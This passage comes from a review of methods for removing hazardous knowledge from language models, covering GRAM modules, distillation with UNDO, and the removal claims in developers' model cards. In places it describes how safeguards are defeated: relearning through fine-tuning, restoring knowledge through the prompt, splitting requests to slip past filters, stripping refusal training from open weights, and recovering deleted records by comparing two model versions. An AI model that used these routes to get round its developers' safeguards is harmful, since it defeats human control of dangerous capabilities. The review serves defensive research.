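SGTM produces two versions of a model, one with the reserved weights and one without. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, is short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. It adds a small group of neurons for each subject to every layer. The output of these neurons and the main ones is

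h_out = Σᵢ mᵢEᵢ(h_in)

where E₁ is the main group, which is always on, and each other Eᵢ is a module that the developer switches on (mᵢ = 1) or off (mᵢ = 0). With four modules there are 2⁴, or 16, configurations. A company could give a vetted laboratory the virology module without the cybersecurity one.

The training rules are looser than SGTM's. Text on virology always changes the virology module and sometimes also changes the shared weights, which happened about half the time in the main experiment. General text always changes the shared weights. In a fifth of cases, a randomly chosen module is also turned on and trained, so that general ability doesn't depend on which modules are on.

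The researchers trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. They scored each model by its compute ratio, the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needed to predict the same text equally well. A ratio of 0.5 means the model matched the ordinary model halfway through its training.

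Deleting a module removed its subject almost as thoroughly as when Roland and colleagues left the text out of training, and general ability stayed close to the ordinary model's. The model may still have known something about the subject. In an earlier experiment on children's stories, one forgotten topic still had a ratio of 0.61 with GRAM and 0.65 with filtering, because stories on different topics share most of their language.

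To test resistance to relearning, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 512 passages about a removed subject, roughly half a million tokens. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to spread its predictions evenly over all words, and the model treated with it recovered the knowledge almost completely. The attack used little text, however; Shilov and colleagues' models needed more than 150 times as much to catch up. Roland and colleagues say the attack represents a limited adversary, and that more data or computation should partly restore the knowledge even in a filtered model.

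Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM's results stayed close to filtering's at every size, and larger GRAM models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed subject. The researchers point out, however, that the larger models still did better on that subject in absolute terms than the smaller ones. The larger models also resisted relearning better. This may be partly because the attack always used the same 512 passages, and half a million tokens is a smaller addition to the larger models' longer training runs.

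GRAM outperformed filtering most clearly when the researchers removed the labels from half the data. Filtering treated unlabelled text as general text, so the model learned any hazardous material in it. GRAM kept all its modules on for unlabelled text, and the relevant module learned more from it than the others did. Deleting the modules then left the model with much less knowledge of the target subjects than filtering did. However, the researchers removed labels at random, whereas a real classifier is more likely to miss unusual or disguised documents. They list this as an open question, along with how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions.

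Anthropic says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will. It also warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them.

### Distillation into a fresh network

Developers must decide to use filtering or confinement before they train a model. For an existing model, they can combine unlearning with distillation, which trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies already use distillation to make smaller and cheaper versions of large models.

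In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a control on the English alone. They then trained the model and a fresh network to copy the control's outputs. The model matched those outputs but still relearned Korean much faster than the fresh network learned it. The results were similar when they used multiplication and division instead of Korean.

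The explanation lies in what the training step responds to. For each word, the student's loss is

L = Σ p_teacher · log(p_teacher / p_student)

where the sum runs over all possible next words. Once the student gives every word the same probability as the teacher, the loss is zero and so is its gradient. Training has no reason to change anything else, so internal patterns that once supported Korean can remain as long as they don't affect the output. In a fresh network those patterns do not exist, and copying a teacher that shows no knowledge of Korean gives training no reason to build them.

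A developer with an existing model usually has no version trained on filtered data to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore applied an unlearning method (gradient difference, MaxEnt or RMU) to the bilingual model, then distilled the result into a fresh network. The student relearned Korean much more slowly than the unlearned teacher, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

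The student can only be as good as its teacher, and in the arithmetic test RMU produced a worse teacher than MaxEnt. After RMU, the teacher scored 62% on addition and subtraction, which it was meant to keep, and 6.8% on multiplication and division, which it was meant to lose. After MaxEnt, it scored 80% and 1.3%. Distillation after RMU still improved resistance, but by less than distillation after MaxEnt.

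Training a fresh network costs about as much as training a model from scratch. To reduce this, the researchers developed UNDO, which damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs the model by distillation:

θ_student = (1 − α)·θ_unlearned + α·β·N

Here N is random noise and β sets its size. If α is 0, the student starts with all the old weights, and if α and β are both 1, it starts from noise alone. Raising α slowed relearning but increased the computation needed for repair. At the strongest setting, a model treated with UNDO resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and required 60 to 80% as much computation. UNDO also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

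Those results come from small models and subjects that are easy to separate. Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on Gemma 2, a published model with about two billion weights, using WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity. UNDO slowed relearning after both MaxEnt and RMU, but it lowered the model's score on MMLU, a general test, by an average of 4.88%. Other methods struck a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. The researchers attribute the lower score to a short repair phase, which used text equal to only 0.015% of Gemma's original training data. A company with the full data might do better, but the experiment doesn't show how much better or what it would cost.

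### Comparison with unlearning after training

No experiment has tested all these methods against the same attack on the same large model. The table combines results from models of very different sizes, so it shows the methods' broad strengths rather than a precise ranking.

| | Resistance to relearning | Extra cost | Harm to other knowledge | Access for trusted users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | Usually fails within a few hundred steps | Low | From slight to severe | Keep the original model |
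| Filtering | That of a model that never had the text, apart from what the filter missed | Under 1% of training for O'Brien and colleagues' classifier | Little on general tests, but it can discard harmless text nearby | Train another model or add the subject later |
| SGTM and GRAM | Close to filtering in small models | 5 or 6% for SGTM on Wikipedia | Slight | Leave the module on |
| Distillation after unlearning | Close to filtering in some small tests | 60 to 80% of a full retraining for UNDO's strongest setting | Noticeable in the one test on a published model | Keep the original model |

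Filtering is cheap only if the model has not yet been trained. A company with a finished model would have to pay for a second full training run, so distillation may be a cheaper way to get similar resistance. If the company already planned to distil the model, unlearning first adds little to the cost.

Anthropic argues that filtering makes it expensive to give only trusted users access to virology, because a model with that knowledge and a model without it need separate training runs. The experiments suggest it would be cheaper to train one filtered model and restore the knowledge for those users. Maiwald and colleagues restored almost all the lost ability of their filtered protein models for under 80 dollars, and a developer could do the same for a vetted laboratory. Roland and colleagues also tested a filtered language model with a small LoRA add-on for each subject. In the main comparison,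 it performed about as well as GRAM and, like GRAM, needed only a fifth of the computation of five separately filtered models.

GRAM did better than the add-ons when a user needed several subjects together. It was as good at virology with all four modules on as with only the virology module, while switching on all four add-ons made the other model worse at every subject. Shilov and colleagues also cite evidence that adding knowledge after pretraining can work less well than including it from the start.

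A company that wants continued access to a GRAM model's hazardous knowledge has to store the modules that contain it. It must delete those modules from any weights it publishes, because anyone who downloads the full set can switch them on. If it keeps the complete model on its own servers, a thief who copies the weights gets the modules too. A thief would get nothing comparable from a filtered model, unless the company also holds a version to which it has added the subject back.

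## Removed knowledge in deployed AI systems

Nearly all the experiments so far used research models or altered copies of published ones. It is harder to establish what companies have done to the models people use, because the main evidence is the companies' own documents.

### What developers disclose

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the most specific account, covering two open-weight models. OpenAI filtered harmful text out of the pretraining data, especially text on hazardous biology, reusing filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o. It also cut several biology datasets by about half, according to the companion study *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025). Halving a dataset weakens what a model learns from it but does not remove the subject from the training data. OpenAI's description of the filters gives no figures for how much text they removed or missed,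 so outsiders can't compare them with the filter that O'Brien and colleagues built.

OpenAI is vaguer about GPT-6 Astra, the hosted model it released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions a pipeline that filters the training data, "including to reduce personal information". The *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure for the European Union, describes the text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety" and lists measures against illegal content. OpenAI names no filter for weapons knowledge, which leaves open whether it used one. The safeguards it describes in detail are refusal training, monitoring, account bans and special access for vetted users.

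Meta says that its protections for the hosted model Muse Spark begin with filtering the training data. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* of April 2026, the company still judged that the model was likely to be "high risk" in chemistry and biology before safeguards. It relied on refusals, detection of persistent misuse and long-term monitoring to reduce that risk. In July, Meta (2026) could not rule out the same level of risk in chemistry, biology or cybersecurity for the next version, Muse Spark 1.1.

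Meta's figures suggest that current models differ mainly in which requests they refuse rather than in what knowledge they contain. Muse Spark scored 88.4% on the biology questions in WMDP, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 88.7% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90.1%. But on a test of hazardous biology requests, the deployed version of Muse Spark refused 98.0%, compared with 75.4% for GPT-5.4 and 59.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Muse Spark could have scored this high on WMDP even if Meta's filter worked. The filter may have targeted a narrower and more dangerous set of documents than WMDP covers, and a capable model can work out some answers from general biology. The questions have also been public since 2024, so they may have been in its training data.

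Anthropic has published research on filtering training data and on removable modules. Neither project shows what a released Claude model learned, because Chen and colleagues trained their models on filtered data for an experiment, and Anthropic has not used the modules in any production model. Anthropic acknowledges that refusal training and classifiers guard against dangerous outputs without changing the knowledge stored in the model.

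Stella Biderman, who worked on O'Brien and colleagues' study, told Fortune (2025) that AI companies have the resources to filter their data but are "incredibly secretive" about whether they do. She attributed the secrecy to competition and fear of copyright claims.

Unlearning does not appear in OpenAI's accounts of how it trained gpt-oss and Astra, or in Meta's summary of its safeguards for Muse Spark. The state of the research may explain its absence. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for open-weight models, describes unlearning as promising but early-stage and technically demanding. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites several critical studies of unlearning, including those by Łucki and colleagues and by Deeb and Roger. Filtering training data has a better record, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites O'Brien and colleagues'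 results on how models trained on filtered data resist harmful fine-tuning.

### Supplying the missing knowledge in a prompt

Even perfect removal affects only a language model's weights. The model can also learn from text in its prompt, a process called in-context learning. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues argue in *UnUnlearning* (2024) that, because of this, unlearning alone cannot control what a model produces.

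Suppose a developer has completely removed the concept of a tiger. The model still knows what a cat is and what "big" and "striped" mean, so a user can describe a big striped cat and ask about that. To prevent this, the developer would also have to remove "big" or "striped", which the model needs in order to understand zebras. If M is the original model, M̂ the unlearned one and X̂ the forbidden questions, the right prompt gives

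M̂(prompt + X̂) ≈ M(X̂)

A model that had never encountered tigers could learn about them from the same description. No unlearning method can remove a concept more thoroughly than never training on it, so none can prevent a model from learning the concept this way. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs.

They expect those filters to be imperfect too. Whether a question is harmful can depend on its context, and an attacker can split a dangerous request into harmless-looking pieces. A refusal can also help an attacker by revealing which recipes are dangerous. The paper makes its argument without experiments, but the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues tested did use information supplied in this way.

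This weakens removal as a defence less when the user has to supply a lot of detail. A user can describe a tiger in three words, but a laboratory procedure may need pages of exact instructions. Someone who has those pages already has much of what the developer wanted to withhold, although a model with good general knowledge of biology could still help them understand the procedure.

Removal therefore still makes the task harder for an unskilled user, who has to know which document she needs, find it and judge whether it is reliable. The Astra system card gives this reply some support, since OpenAI reasons there that someone seeking to cause severe biological or chemical harm would probably need repeated, tailored help across many steps. If the model lacked the relevant knowledge, she might have to find another document at each step. This is compatible with Shumailov and colleagues' position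 that unlearning is an incomplete solution but not a useless one.

### Web search and agent memory

Web search removes part of that burden. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to use a browsing tool to search the web and open pages, so they can find information they did not learn in training. A model that lacks a hazardous biology fact could look it up the same way, and the user would not have to know which paper to ask for. In a system with search, removal mainly protects information that is hard to find online or that the search tool blocks.

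Agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools, often keep notes between sessions. Suppose a research group's agent reads a paper on a dangerous procedure and stores a summary. The group later replaces the underlying model with one that has unlearned the subject. When someone next asks a related question, the agent retrieves the summary, and the new model can use it as the old one did.

Xu and colleagues' survey of unlearning lists many places where information can remain after its removal from a model, including document collections, caches, long-term memories and records of past tasks. To remove it from the whole system, an operator would have to delete the original record, everything derived from it, such as summaries, and anything that could restore it, such as backups. The operator would also have to test the system again later, because an update or a conversation with another agent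 could bring the information back. If an outside company holds a copy, confirmation that it received the deletion request does not prove that it deleted anything.

Removed knowledge can also return when a company trains its next model on text generated by older ones. OpenAI used text generated by GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to train Astra, and it may also train on conversations from ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. If a developer removes hazardous documents from its web data but also trains on text from an unfiltered older model, that text could reintroduce the same facts, so the developer would need to filter it too.

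### Earlier copies

A company can stop offering a hosted model, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. OpenAI says open-weight models carry a different kind of risk partly because it can't revoke access or add safeguards after release. If a company later releases a version with some knowledge removed, the copies people already have still contain that knowledge. People may also be able to extract it from a hosted model if the company continues to offer the older version.

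The two versions together can also reveal more than the new one alone. Consider a linear model with weights w that has learned to give the answer y to an input x. Its loss on that record is (w·x − y)², so one step of gradient ascent changes the weights to

w′ = w + 2η(w·x − y)x

Subtracting the old weights from the new ones leaves a multiple of x, so the difference points in the direction of the deleted record. The exception is when the model's answer was already exactly right, because then the weights don't change.

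An attacker can't recover a record this easily from a large network, because the effects of many steps and many deleted texts are mixed together. But the risk extends beyond toy examples. Sarmasarkar and colleagues mention attacks that reconstruct deleted records by comparing the two models, and Shumailov and colleagues cite work in which unlearning increased the leakage of private data.

This kind of leakage matters most for private records, because an attacker may not know what to ask the old model. It matters less for dangerous procedures, which an attacker can ask the old model for directly.

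### Three kinds of access

The value of removal depends on which other safeguards the company can keep in place.

| Setting | What a user can do | Safeguards outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Ask questions and supply documents | Checks on questions and answers, account bans, vetted access |
| Hosted model with customer fine-tuning | Also retrain the model on uploaded examples | The same, plus checks on the uploaded examples |
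| Open-weight model | Change any weight and run the model privately | None that the user cannot switch off |

For a hosted model, removing knowledge is one of several safeguards. Astra's safeguards include classifiers that monitor its internal activity in higher-risk uses and can pause an answer for another check. A fast classifier also screens all conversations for hazardous subjects and passes suspicious text to a slower model, which can block the response. When SecureBio, an outside organisation, tested a version with safeguards, it refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. When it failed to refuse a request, its answer was not necessarily dangerous.

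Removal could help with requests that get past these checks, because it fails for different reasons. Suppose refusal training and a classifier each miss 10% of hazardous requests. If their failures are unrelated, 1% of those requests get past both, but if the same disguises work on both, up to 10% do. OpenAI trains Astra's biological refusals separately from its classifiers to make their failures less alike. The failures of removal should be more independent still, because disguising a request cannot extract a fact the model lacks. Unlearning that only suppresses the knowledge loses much of this advantage.

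Removal would also still apply if someone stole the weights, whereas the company's monitoring would not.

How a developer removes knowledge from a hosted model matters a great deal when customers can fine-tune it. In Łucki and colleagues' tests, ten unrelated examples undid most of RMU's effect, and a customer could upload similar ones without triggering any filter. If the developer had filtered the pretraining data instead, the customer would generally have to upload text on the hazardous subject, which the company could detect. This is not guaranteed, since permitted data restored part of what the protein models lacked. The company can still check the customised model's answers, because the model runs on the company's servers.

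For an open-weight model, removal is almost the only safeguard that an attacker can't switch off or skip. The smaller gpt-oss model runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, so people can use it without a company's permission or servers. The card for *Muse Glimmer 30B*, an open-weight model that Meta released in August 2026, lists training to refuse harmful requests, but refusal training is easy to undo for anyone who has the weights. Filtering the training data lasts longer, but it is best understood as a delay, which stops people who lack the text, the skill or the patience to undo it.

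The protection also depends on which models other developers release. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with other open-weight models. On most of the evaluations, at least one existing model came close to the same score without any special training. Removing dangerous knowledge from one model therefore achieves little if an attacker can download a comparable model that still contains it.

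### Evidence from the developers

OpenAI's fine-tuning test is one of the most demanding that a developer has described for a released model with filtered data. The company's internal safety group concluded that even after fine-tuning, gpt-oss-120b did not reach its "High" level, which in biology concerns help for a novice pursuing a known pathogen. The test does not show how much the filter contributed to this result, which would require running the same attack on an otherwise identical model trained without the filter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that researchers still don't know how to rigorously estimate the worst a model could do after realistic tampering.

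METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's methods for this test and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI reported adopting nine, and METR believes the company at least partly addressed all six of the most urgent. In response to one recommendation, OpenAI added laboratory protocols with deliberate errors to the attacker's training data. Such a review can find weaknesses in a test, but it does not independently repeat the test. Most of the other evidence on deployed models also comes from their developers, including the outside results that OpenAI chose to publish in the Astra system card.

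These tests count correct answers, refusals or the scores that an attacker can recover, but they don't measure how much harm is prevented. Real use provides little evidence of that, because when a person gives up after a model fails to answer, nothing shows what she would have done with the answer. Researchers could get closer by using an ordinary laboratory technique as a harmless substitute. They could filter it out of one of two otherwise identical models, randomly assign beginners to the models, and compare how many in each group manage to carry out the technique, with and without web search.
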